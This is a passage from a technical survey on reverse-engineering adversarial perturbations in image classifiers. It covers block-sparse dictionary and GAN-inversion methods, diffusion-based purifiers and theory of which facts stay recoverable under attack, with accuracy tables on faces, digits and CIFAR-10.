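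Face images usually have more pixels, which can prevent such forced overlaps, but Theorem 5.5 has another problem there. Suppose the correct clean and attack blocks have m columns each, and all 2m columns are independent. The sum of a unit vector's squared inner products with these columns averages 1 over perpendicular directions in their span, so there is some direction v in which ‖Bᵀv‖₂ is at most 1 for both correct blocks. The theorem requires ‖Bᵀv‖₂ to stay below that level for every wrong block B and every unit vector v in the correct span, including clean images of the right person. But if such an image has a typical inner product of 0.5 with photographs of someone else, ‖Bᵀv‖₂ for that other person's block is about 0.5√m, which exceeds 1 once m is above 4. The face photographs discussed earlier had an average inner product above 0.5.

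Thaker and colleagues don't report checking either condition on their data. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work well even when they fail. In that case, the theorems don't explain its success.

### From the correct blocks to the exact pair

The theorems guarantee that the class and the attack type are identified correctly. Recovering the exact clean signal and perturbation also requires that the spans of the two correct blocks intersect only at zero, as with any two known subspaces, and that x' fit the blocks exactly.

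Real inputs don't fit exactly, since a new digit is not a perfect combination of 200 others. The penalties λ_s and λ_a add error too, because they shrink the coefficients even when the algorithm picks the correct blocks. The effect of these errors depends on the constant C from earlier, which for two subspaces is 1 divided by the sine of the smallest angle between them. For two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space, that angle is about 29°, so C is about 2. The actual blocks aren't random, and an attack that resembles differences between clean images could make the angle much smaller.

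The published results report only the percentages of labels and attack types identified correctly. They do not include a measure of how close the recovered x or δ is to the true one.

### Results on faces

Extended Yale B contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting, so it suits the assumption of one subspace per class. The network under attack has three layers and labels 96.3% of clean photographs correctly. In the table, "clean blocks only" means fitting x' with D_s alone, and "network on recovered x" means passing the recovered clean image to the original network. All values are accuracies in percent.

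| Attack on faces | Network alone | Clean blocks only | Clean and attack blocks | Network on recovered x | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.02 | 15.1 | 79 | 97 | 93 | 52 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.75 | 4.2 | 51 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| ℓ1, ε = 15 | 53.7 | 81 | 96 | 93 | 39 |
| Average | 24.3 | 70.3 | 96.3 | 91 | 55.7 |

The attack dictionary raises the average label accuracy by 26 points, and its effect on the recovered image is even larger. When Thaker and colleagues fitted x' with clean blocks only, the network labelled 2.3% of the recovered images correctly, about the same as guessing among 38 people. With the attack dictionary, it labelled 91% correctly. This is the best evidence that the method removes at least the harmful part of δ.

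The strength of the ℓ∞ attack is uncertain because the results list ε = 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image), while the appendix gives ε = 0.1 (about 26 steps). The appendix's step size of 0.003 and 100 iterations would be enough to reach either limit.

### Results on digits

MNIST fits the assumptions less well because images of one digit don't form a subspace. Thaker and colleagues argue that combinations of nearby images can still approximate a curved set locally. They compare their method with adversarial training, including MSD, a variant by Maini and colleagues that trains one network against attacks in all three norms.

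| Attack on digits | Network alone | Trained against ℓ∞ | MSD | Clean blocks only | Clean and attack blocks | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 92 | 94 | – |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 | 62.7 | 54 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 76 | 85.3 | 46 |
| ℓ1, ε = 10 | 42.0 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 75 | 86.0 | 36.6 |
| Average over attacks | 28.7 | 73.6 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 82.8 | 51.9 |

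The block method's average of 82.8% is 15 points above that of MSD, the best of the three methods trained against several norms. It is about nine points above that of the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but that network beats the block method by 13 points on ℓ∞ attacks.

The comparison also seems to favour the block method, whose attacker targeted the undefended network and ignored the decomposition. The adversarially trained networks probably faced attacks computed against them, since one trained against ℓ1 attacks scored 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

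The network's accuracy on the recovered digits averages 82.6%, almost the same as the block method's accuracy. This is weaker evidence about x than the result for faces, because the recovered image is a combination of training images of the predicted class. The network may therefore assign it to that class even when it is far from the original image.

The tables don't show how much the gain depends on using known attacks. A dictionary of 6,000 other columns might also absorb part of δ and leave a cleaner fit. The earlier joint program for face recognition, which represents δ with single pixels, would have been a natural comparison.

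### Identifying the attack type

Guessing among three attack types would be right one third of the time. The average accuracy is clearly better, at 55.7% for faces and 51.9% for digits, but most of the gain comes from ℓ2 attacks on faces and ℓ∞ attacks on digits. For ℓ1 attacks, the accuracies of 39% and 36.6% are barely above chance.

Part of the difficulty may be that the attacks are computed from the same gradient. For the earlier example g = (2, −1, 4, −2), the one-step ℓ2 attack is 26° from the ℓ∞ attack and 37° from the ℓ1 attack. If a gradient's entries look like draws from a normal distribution, the angle between its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is about 37° regardless of image size. The one-step ℓ1 attack's angles to the other two grow with image size, but the experiments used Tramèr and Boneh's version, which changes many entries and may be harder to distinguish.

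Thaker and colleagues also tested three attacks on digits that were not in the dictionary.

| New attack on digits | Clean blocks only | Clean and attack blocks | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, momentum iterative method | 59.5 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner | 89.1 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| ℓ2, decoupled direction and norm | 88.8 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Average | 79.1 | 82.9 | 65.7 |

The attack dictionary improves label accuracy only for the momentum method, which resembles PGD. For the two new ℓ2 attacks, it lowers accuracy by about two points. These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, so the dictionary may have had less to remove.

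The method identifies the type of these new attacks better than it identifies the type of PGD attacks with the same norm. Thaker and colleagues conclude that combinations of PGD attacks approximate the new attacks well enough to determine the norm. But identifying the norm is easier than reproducing δ, because a block can fit poorly and still fit better than the other two.

In another test on digits, they kept the dictionaries fixed and increased the ε of the test attacks. Attack types became easier to identify, while labels became harder. A larger perturbation stands out more from the digit but also hides more of it. They suggest this may explain the lower label accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

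### What happens if the attacker knows the dictionaries

Thaker and colleagues describe their method mainly as a way to analyse attacks rather than as a defence, and they report no adaptive attack on the decomposition. This omission matters more than it would for sparse pixel changes, because the block model covers only perturbations that lie in the listed blocks, while the uniqueness results for sparse changes cover every perturbation of at most t pixels.

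An attacker who targets the decomposition and the network together follows different gradients from those used to build D_a, so the new perturbation may lie outside every block. The attacker could also choose a perturbation that resembles clean images of another class, so that D_s represents part of it. Adding such attacks to D_a would change the decomposition, and the attacker could then attack the new version.

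## Replacing the clean-signal dictionary with a generative model

The block model's class subspaces work well for faces under changing light but poorly for most other photographs. The average of a horse facing left and a horse facing right is a blur with two heads, so the span of a class contains many vectors that don't show the class. A new horse in a new position may also lie far outside the span. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the block method labels only 17% of attacked photographs correctly.

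That figure comes from *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, which keeps the attack dictionary but replaces the clean blocks with a trained image generator.

### The model and the algorithm

The generator G comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. G turns a short vector of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image. The other network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training adjusts G until this becomes difficult. After training, G stays fixed, and the signal set contains every image G(z). This set is curved, so it doesn't have to include mixtures of its images.

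The attacked input is now x' ≈ G(z) + D_a c_a, and the method solves

minimise ‖x' − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂

The attack dictionary D_a is built as before, with 6,000 columns. The penalty applies only to the attack coefficients. The problem is convex in c_a but usually not in z, so an algorithm can get stuck. The method alternates between the two unknowns for 500 rounds:

1. Change z by a small gradient step that reduces the squared residual.
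2. Do the same for c_a.
3. Shorten each block of c_a by a fixed amount, and set any block shorter than that amount to zero.

The starting code comes from Defense-GAN, an earlier defence that searches for the generated image closest to x' and doesn't model the attack. For digits, it tries ten random codes, improves each for 100 steps and keeps the best. The weight λ is 35% of the value at which all attack coefficients would become zero. Finally, the original network labels G(z), and the method picks the attack type whose block alone leaves the smallest residual.

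### Convergence without the penalty

The first convergence theorem sets λ = 0 and assumes that some pair (z*, c*) fits x' exactly. Let f(z, c) be the squared residual. The main assumption, called a local error bound, is that there is a μ > 0 such that every point (z, c) on the algorithm's path satisfies

‖∇_z f‖₂² + ‖∇_c f‖₂² ≥ μ² (‖z − z*‖₂² + ‖c − c*‖₂²)

On this path, the gradient can therefore be small only near (z*, c*). The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, a step size within a certain range, and μ above about 1.9√(ρε), where ρ and −ε are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of f. They measure how sharply f curves upwards and downwards, respectively. Under these conditions, each round multiplies the squared distance to (z*, c*) by at most a fixed factor below 1. For a step size of 1/ρ and a negligible ε, this factor is 1 − μ²/ρ².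 If μ is a tenth of ρ, the squared distance halves within about 69 rounds.

The error bound assumes much of the uniqueness that we want to prove. At a second exact pair, the residual is zero, so both gradients and the left side of the inequality are zero, but the right side is positive. The assumption therefore excludes every second exact pair on the path. It also keeps the path away from such pairs, because the gradient at a distance r from one is at most about ρr. Other exact pairs may still exist off the path. The theorem's assumptions also don't ensure that (z*, c*) is the attacker's pair, so if the inequality holds for a wrong exact pair, the theorem guarantees fast convergence to that pair.

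When λ = 0, it is easy to find wrong pairs that fit x' exactly. If the 6,000 columns of D_a span the space of 784-pixel images, then for every code z some c_a satisfies D_a c_a = x' − G(z), so every generated image is a possible clean signal. For each image, the coefficient vectors that fit form a 5,216-dimensional set. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 entries, which is still fewer than the number of columns. The appendix derives values of ρ and ε for a simple generator, but the derivation works only if D_a sends no nonzero coefficient vector to zero, which is impossible for a matrix with more columns than rows.

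Thaker and colleagues conjecture that the error bound holds in practice and leave a proof for particular types of network to future work. Measuring μ requires knowing the true pair, so they used artificial data from single-layer generators. With a code of length 2 and an output of length 100, μ averaged 0.013 and the algorithm reliably found the true pair. The theorem doesn't cover these generators because they use a variant of ReLU with a kink at zero. Thaker and colleagues also derive the bound for generators whose weights closely resemble random ones, but the weights of trained generators are usually far from random. They report no measurement of μ for a generator of real images.

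### What the penalty and the starting point decide

In this two-pixel example, every code z can fit the attacked input exactly. Clean images have two equal pixels, so G(z) = (z, z). The attack dictionary has two blocks of one column each, (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1), and the attacked input is (0.6, 0.4). The table gives the attack coefficients that produce an exact fit for three codes.

| Code z | Clean image | First attack coefficient | Second attack coefficient | Penalty (sum of sizes) |
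|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, every value of z is equally good. With a very small λ, the method picks the code whose leftover x' − G(z) has the smallest penalty, which here is z = 0.5. But z = 0.6 also needs only one known attack, so an attacker who used the second attack on (0.6, 0.6) would produce the same input, and the method would return the wrong pair. Doubling the weight on the first block raises that block's penalty at z = 0.5 to 0.28 and changes the answer to z = 0.6, but both pairs still fit the input.

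With λ = 0, the starting point determines which exact fit is found instead. In this linear example, gradient descent with small steps ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. Starting with no attack, it ends at about z = 0.53 from z = 0.5 and at about z = 0.59 from z = 0.9. The penalty removes this dependence here because the problem is convex, but with a real generator the starting point can still matter.

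It is hard to tell what the attack dictionary contributes to the recovered image. According to the appendix, Defense-GAN's starting image already looks similar to a clean one, and the later rounds make it possible to classify the attack. The published tables don't include Defense-GAN alone, so they don't show how much the later rounds improve the label.

The second convergence theorem covers λ > 0 and assumes that the steps always make progress in proportion to how far the objective is above its minimum. That gap then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − μ/(2ρ) per round, where μ is now the constant in this assumption. The guarantee covers only the objective's value, so if two pairs share the lowest value, the method could return either. The minimizing pair also generally differs from the true pair, because the penalty shrinks the attack coefficients. If G can produce the attacked input itself,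 the objective reaches its minimum of zero when the method treats that input as clean.

### What a uniqueness theorem would need

*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (Aberdam, Simon and Elad, 2020) proves a uniqueness theorem for the related problem of recovering the code z from a clean image G(z). The proof uses the fact that ReLU units often output zero, which makes each hidden layer of the generator a sparse vector. If the number of active units in the last hidden layer is less than half the spark of the final weight matrix, the image determines that layer, by the same counting argument as for two sparse bases. The argument then repeats for each earlier layer.

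With random weights, the number of active units must at least double from one hidden layer to the next. A generator of 784-pixel images with two hidden layers could have a code of length at most 196, with at most 196 active units in the first layer and 392 in the second. The general theorem also covers trained weights and doesn't depend on the algorithm, but it guarantees uniqueness only among codes that meet the sparsity limits.

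To separate an attack, however, we need only the image to be unique, not the code. Aberdam and colleagues also allow an error of bounded length in the image, but then they guarantee only stable recovery of the code, with an error bound that is multiplied by another factor at every hidden layer.

The difference condition requires that no nonzero difference between two generated images is also a difference between two allowed perturbations. If every perturbation lies in the span of one block of 200 columns, the difference between two of them lies in a space of at most 400 dimensions. With class subspaces, the clean differences took up another 400, and the total of 800 forced an overlap in 784 dimensions. With a code of length 100, the differences between generated images form a curved set of at most 200 dimensions, so the total is at most 600, which is below 784.

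A generator can therefore remove an obstacle that made uniqueness impossible for the digit dictionaries. This count doesn't prove uniqueness, because the difference between two generated images may still be one that known attacks can produce. The count also depends on δ using only one block, which the penalty encourages but doesn't enforce.

### Results on digits, clothing and photographs

*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* compares the new method with the block method on three datasets, using a different pretrained generator for each. All values are accuracies in percent.

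| Images | Attack | Label, clean blocks | Label, generator | Attack type, clean blocks | Attack type, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ℓ∞ | 77.3 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| Digits | ℓ2 | 85.3 | 89.6 | 46 | 63 |
| Digits | ℓ1 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 36.6 | 95.8 |
| Digits | Average | 82.8 | 84.2 | 51.9 | 83.7 |
| Clothing | ℓ∞ | 16 | 63 | 30 | 42 |
| Clothing | ℓ2 | 20 | 68 | 55 | 59 |
| Clothing | ℓ1 | 35 | 68 | 15 | 48 |
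| Clothing | Average | 23.7 | 66.3 | 33.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 15 | 76 | 14 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 18 | 87 | 36 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 18 | 71 | 63 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 17 | 78 | 37.7 | 56 |

For digits, the generator hardly changes label accuracy but raises attack-type accuracy by 32 points. Thaker and colleagues explain that a better model of the clean image leaves less error in the part that the attack dictionary has to fit. For clothing and photographs, where class subspaces fit badly, the generator mainly improves label accuracy.

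The CIFAR-10 results come from only 100 test images, so the 44% for ℓ1 attacks has a 95% margin of error of about ten points and may be no better than guessing among three types. The block method did better on this attack, at 63%.

The method also may not recover the ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10, which is very small. The appendix lists a limit of 0.05 on its ℓ2 norm, an average of less than 0.001 per entry, or about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. Unless G reproduces photographs to within 0.05, most of x' − G(z) is image detail that G missed. The method could still identify the attack type correctly, but that would be weak evidence that D_a c_a is close to δ. The results include sample images but no measured error in x or δ.

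Thaker and colleagues attribute the weak attack-type results on CIFAR-10 to the network under attack, a large WideResNet. They say their argument for the attack dictionary covers only locally linear, fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network for digits also has convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, yet the method identified 83.7% of attack types there. On the clothing network, which has the same architecture as the digit network, it identified only 49.7%. How well the generator fits clean images probably matters too.

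### Purifiers that score the image and the perturbation

A purifier is a defence that changes the input before classification, usually to make it more like clean data. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. Such a model can also estimate how probable an image is, so it can serve as a prior, a rule for ranking possible clean images before considering x'.

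Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, score the whole pair. Their objective adds the log-probability of the clean image, the log-probability of the perturbation and a term for how well the two reproduce x'. For additive attacks, it becomes

minimise U(x) + λ₁‖δ‖₂² + λ₂‖x' − x − δ‖₂²

where U(x) is the diffusion model's error when it removes noise from a noisy copy of x. The search starts at x = x' and δ = 0.

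For any candidate x, the best δ is (λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂))(x' − x). With the CIFAR-10 settings, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 5, this is 98% of the difference. Substituting this δ into the objective leaves U(x) + 0.098‖x' − x‖₂², so the method searches for a plausible image near x'. It places no constraint on the direction of δ. Since clean images can vary continuously, the difference condition fails, as it did for an ordinary size limit.

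Nan and colleagues show that if every perturbation δ is equally likely, whatever its size, the objective reduces to the probability of the clean signal x alone. This happens because δ can account for any difference between x and the attacked input x'. Every input would then have the same best answer, the most probable image, and only the starting point and early stopping would keep the result related to x'.

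Their experiments suggest that stopping early matters. Against patches on traffic signs, accuracy rose to 74.2% after 500 steps but fell to 60.7% after 1,000, which they attribute to over-optimising the perturbation. If the true pair had the lowest score, we would expect further steps to help. Against distortions of the same signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% depending on λ₁ and λ₂.

The method has a clearer advantage when the defender knows that the attack was a blur, a patch or a distortion, because this narrows the possible perturbations much more than a size limit does. It correctly labelled an average of 73.9% of attacked traffic signs across these three types and additive attacks, compared with 47.6% for the best earlier purifier tested.

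A scoring rule can return a single best pair even when other pairs also fit the input, and the true pair may be one with low probability. In the two-pixel example, changing a weight changed which pair scored best. A better prior should select the true pair more often, but uniqueness requires assumptions that exclude every other pair.

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use no trained image model in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*. They first average neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation more like ordinary random noise, and fit a compressed representation to the coarse image. They then enlarge the result and refine it. Fitting x' closely at full resolution would bring the perturbation back, so they add an auxiliary vector δ* to the reconstruction before comparing it with x'. They state that δ* "does not exactly represent the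 true adversarial perturbation". A second term keeps the result close to the enlarged coarse image.

In measurements on CIFAR-10, reconstructions of clean images have a typical error of about 0.035 per entry, more than the 8/255 ≈ 0.031 by which the attacker may change any entry. Subtracting the reconstruction from x' would therefore give a poor estimate of δ. But the reconstructions of a clean image and its attacked version differ by only about 0.010, so the classifier receives nearly the same image in both cases, though neither reconstruction matches the original exactly.

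*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) searches near x' for an image that a denoising model restores well after random noise is added. The paper proves that, under idealised local conditions, the result approaches a local peak in the model's probability density as the noise shrinks. Many clean images may lie around the same peak, so finding it doesn't recover the one the attacker started with. It may still help the classifier, which tends to be more accurate on typical images. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the input, but uses a model that fills in hidden patches of an image.

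### How these methods were attacked

The accuracies below are for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, or 0.03 for the generator with the attack dictionary.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with attack dictionary | PGD on the classifier only | – | 76% |
| Nan and colleagues | White-box gradient attack on the defence | 89.7% | 82.8% |
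| Lin and colleagues, ordinary classifier | AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| Lin and colleagues, adversarially trained classifier | AutoAttack | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| Hoang and colleagues, search radius 3 | PGD on the classifier only | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Hoang and colleagues, search radius 3 | PGD on purifier and classifier | 85.7% | 69.1% |

The last two rows show how much testing only against attacks on the classifier can overstate robustness. The gap is even larger with a smaller search radius of 2, where accuracy is 87.9% when the attacker ignores the purifier and 48.2% when the attacker includes it. The generator with the attack dictionary has been tested only against attacks on the classifier alone.

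Even in the harder test, the attacker runs the purifier but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged, so a more accurate gradient might lower the 69.1%. The attacker does know the random numbers that the purifier uses, which matters because one purifier with 85.9% clean accuracy fell to 16.8% under such an attack in earlier tests that Hoang and colleagues cite. Nan and colleagues also add random noise at each step, but they don't describe giving the attacker that noise or averaging over it.

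In an additional test, Lin and colleagues average over 20 random runs, but they don't explain how gradients pass through their optimisation. They argue that their purifier is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters. The sparse Fourier defence had no trained parameters in its recovery step either, and the 2020 adaptive attack still broke it. Lin and colleagues' purifier adds about five points to the 67.7% that the adversarially trained classifier achieves alone.

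## What can be known when the pair is not unique

Two pairs that fit the same attacked input x' can differ in some pixels and match in the rest. They can also differ in every pixel and still show the same digit. A defender can safely use any fact that holds for every pair that fits x', even without knowing which pair is true.

### Facts that survive sparse changes

In *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026) work out which facts these are when the attacker changes only a few entries. Their model is y = Ax + e, where x is a vector of coefficients and Ax is the clean signal. In the notation used so far, this is x' = Dc + δ. The matrix D has n rows, one per pixel, and N columns, one per atom. The perturbation δ changes at most t pixels, with t below n/2. The coefficients c don't have to be sparse.

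One of the paper's examples has five pixels and two coefficients. The first coefficient sets pixels 1 to 3, and the second sets pixels 4 and 5. If the attacker can change one pixel, two pairs of clean signal and perturbation fit the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

| Coefficients | Clean signal | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

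The second coefficient could be 0 or 1. The first must be 1, because the attacker can spoil only one of its three copies.

Halder and colleagues use three definitions to make this general.

- A robust function is a function of c that has the same value for all coefficient vectors that fit the same attacked input. In the example, "the first coefficient" is one.
- The ambiguity set contains every vector v for which Dv has at most 2t nonzero entries. These are the differences between coefficient vectors that can fit the same input, as in the difference condition.
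- The robust subspace is what remains when we delete 2t rows of D, take all combinations of the remaining rows, and keep only the vectors that we get whichever 2t rows we delete.

The number of deleted rows is 2t, although the attacker changes only t pixels, because two rival perturbations can each change a different set of t pixels. In the example, deleting any single row leaves a copy of each coefficient, which would wrongly suggest that both are safe. Deleting rows 4 and 5 together removes the second coefficient, but no pair of deleted rows removes the first. The robust subspace therefore contains only the multiples of (1, 0).

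### The most that any rule can recover

Let U be the projection onto the robust subspace. In the example, U maps c = (c₁, c₂) to (c₁, 0). By the main theorem, Uc is robust, and every other robust function can be computed from Uc.

1. A function is robust exactly when adding a vector from the ambiguity set never changes its value. If Dv has at most 2t nonzero entries, we can divide them between two perturbations of at most t entries each, so c and c + v fit the same input.
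2. For each choice of 2t rows, the vectors that the other rows send to zero form a subspace. The ambiguity set is the union of these subspaces. A vector is perpendicular to all of them exactly when it is a combination of the remaining rows for every choice, which means that it lies in the robust subspace. U therefore sends the whole ambiguity set to zero, so Uc is robust.
3. Any vector that U sends to zero is a sum of vectors from the ambiguity set. Adding them to c one at a time never changes the value of a robust function, so the function depends only on Uc.

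The clean value of a pixel is the inner product of its row with c, so it is robust exactly when that row lies in the robust subspace. Here the subspace contains the rows of pixels 1 to 3 but not those of pixels 4 and 5.

The theorem covers facts that a single rule can recover from every possible input, but a particular input may reveal more. The input (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) limits the second coefficient to 0 or 1, whereas Uc gives no information about it. If the input is (5, 1, 1, 0, 0), the attacker has used the one allowed change on pixel 1, so the second coefficient must be 0.

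The other example has five coefficients, but the clean signal depends only on a, the average of the first three, and b, the average of the last two. The signal is (a, b, a + b, a, b), and the attacker can again change one pixel. With c = (1, 2, 3, 4, 6), a is 2, b is 5 and the clean signal is (2, 5, 7, 2, 5). Suppose the attacker changes pixel 1 to 9. Pixels 2 and 5 both give b = 5, so pixel 3 gives a = 7 − 5 = 2. Pixel 4 also gives a = 2, so pixel 1 is the one that changed.

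This works for a change to any single pixel. Changing only a or only b alters three pixels, and changing both alters at least four, so any two distinct clean signals differ in at least three pixels and the pair (x, δ) is unique. Only the coefficients are ambiguous, and they would be even without an attack. The projection keeps the two averages, giving Uc = (2, 2, 2, 5, 5).

### Computing the robust facts

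To find Uc, the defender can choose any ĉ that gives x' − Dĉ as few nonzero entries as possible, then compute Uĉ. The true perturbation has at most t nonzero entries, so x' − Dĉ does too. Then ĉ − c is in the ambiguity set, so Uĉ = Uc. In the first example, (1, 1) and (1, 0) both need one changed pixel, and U maps both to (1, 0).

Both parts of this calculation are hard in general. Finding the smallest number of changed entries is the kind of search that motivated ℓ1 methods, and Halder and colleagues leave open when an ℓ1 program would recover the same facts. They prove that computing the robust subspace is also NP-hard. Even deciding whether that subspace is the whole space means deciding whether some nonzero v makes Dv nonzero in at most 2t entries, a known NP-complete problem. Their exact algorithm tries every set of 2t rows, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁹ such sets for a 784-pixel image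 with ten changed pixels.

For some matrices the answer is simple. If the entries of D are independent draws from a normal distribution, then with probability 1 the robust subspace is everything when t ≤ (n − N)/2 and contains only zero when t is larger. Take n = 100 pixels and N = 20 atoms:

- With t = 40, deleting 80 rows leaves 20, which are enough to determine all 20 coefficients.
- With t = 41, deleting 82 rows leaves 18. Different sets of 18 rows span different subspaces, and only the zero vector lies in all of them.

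The theorem shows that recovery is still possible at t = (n − N)/2, although the paper's introduction says it fails there. An efficient program may fail at a much smaller t, since an adversary can defeat ℓ1 regression by changing about 24% of the entries.

The failure at 41 changes is also only the worst case. A rival clean signal agrees with the true one in at most 19 pixels. To fit x' with 41 changes, the rival must match x' in 59 pixels. At most 19 of those can be pixels the attack left unchanged, so at least 40 of the 41 changed values must match the rival. An attacker can arrange this, but random errors almost never would.

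Partial recovery occurs when D has more structure. In one of the paper's applications, each measurement is the total delay along a path through a small computer network, and one measurement may be false. The delays of two links are robust, and so is the sum of three others, although none of the three is robust individually. If two measurements may be false, nothing is robust.

Another application measures randomly chosen cosine coefficients of a signal, often several times each. A coefficient is robust exactly when it has been measured more than 2t times. With 3,600 measurements of 512 coefficients, each coefficient is measured seven times on average. In the simulation, only one coefficient was still robust at t = 8, and none at t = 9.

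The theorem holds for any D, but it gives little information about photographs if the atoms can build every possible image, as a full set of cosine waves can. Two clean signals can then differ in any single pixel, so nothing is robust. The two-basis theory avoids this by limiting the number of nonzero coefficients. Halder and colleagues also consider sparse signals measured without errors, but in that case they can only describe the answer as the set of all sparse vectors that fit the measurements.

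### From pixels to labels

Even fewer facts can be known exactly when the attack is dense. Suppose the clean signals fill a subspace and the attacker can add any δ with norm at most ε. Two clean signals at most 2ε apart can produce the same input, so a robust function must have the same value for both. We can get from any clean signal to any other in steps of at most 2ε, as in the last part of the proof above, so the function is constant over the clean signals and reveals nothing. The defender can still find a range for a pixel or a coefficient.

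A robust function can take different values only if the clean signals fall into groups more than 2ε apart. The class label may be such a function, since the earlier distance test determines it if clean images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart.

For example, suppose each clean image has a single grey level, with levels from 0 to 0.4 counting as dark and those from 0.6 to 1 as light. If an attack can change grey levels by at most ε = 0.08, an attacked level of 0.45 could have come from anything between 0.37 and 0.4, so the clean image was dark even though its exact level is unknown. With ε = 0.1, the gap between the classes equals 2ε, and an attacked level of 0.5 could have come from either 0.4 (dark) or 0.6 (light). To guarantee that the class can be recovered, the gap must therefore be larger than 2ε. For sparse attacks that change at most t pixels, images from different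 classes must differ in more than 2t pixels.

A label can be determined and still be hard to find. A defender who knew every clean image could pick any within ε of x' and return its label, but in practice the defender has only a sample. Suppose every clean image has a training image of its own class within distance r. Then the nearest training image to x' has the right label if the classes are more than 2ε + r apart. If the CIFAR-10 distance given earlier also holds for new photographs, this guarantee requires r to be below 0.212 − 0.062 = 0.15. We can't tell from the distance between classes whether r is that small.

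Thaker and colleagues remark that the label can also be determined in their block model when the clean and attack blocks overlap. They argue that attacks depend on the class of the image, so the attack block carries information about the class. Suppose that clean images of class 1 and attacks on them are all multiples of (1, 0, 0), while clean images of class 2 are multiples of (0, 1, 0) and attacks on them are multiples of (0, 0, 1). The input (3, 0, 0) could be (3, 0, 0) with no attack or (2, 0, 0) with an attack of (1, 0, 0), but it can only come from class 1.

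The remark has no separate proof and needs a further condition. The combined span of the clean and attack blocks for one class must intersect the combined span for any other class only at zero. The digit dictionaries can't satisfy this condition if the columns in each pair of blocks are linearly independent, because of the forced overlap described earlier.

### When a small change alters the true class

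The argument about gaps assumes that the classes are far enough apart. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail at size limits that researchers commonly use. They distinguish sensitivity attacks, in which a small change alters only the classifier's label, from invariance attacks, in which a small change alters only the label a person would give.

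Researchers made invariance attacks on handwritten digits by taking a test image and finding the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. For attacks that change few pixels, they then copied only parts of the difference, such as the stroke that turns a 3 into a 5. They also edited some images by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

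| Limit on the change | Made by | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (25.9 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

The label condition requires digits of different classes to be more than 2ε apart, but each successful ℓ∞ attack gives two readable digits of different classes that are at most ε apart. At these limits, a digit's label is therefore not always determined.

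A data set can hide this problem because the gap between its classes can be wider than the gap between classes among all the images that people can label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits, so even an infinitely large version might not include their altered images.

The problem also affects robustness guarantees. One network has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images that the program altered at this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, the labels matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label, even when people see another digit.

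The correct label depends on what the defender wants. In the additive model, the aim is to find the class of x, so if an attacker turns a 3 into a 5, the answer is 3, even though a person who sees only x' would answer 5. On the successful attacks that changed few pixels, Bafna and colleagues' sparse Fourier defence agreed with people on 38% of images, compared with 80% for a network with no defence. The defence did what its designers intended if it removed the added strokes and returned the original digit, but the published figures don't show how often this happened.

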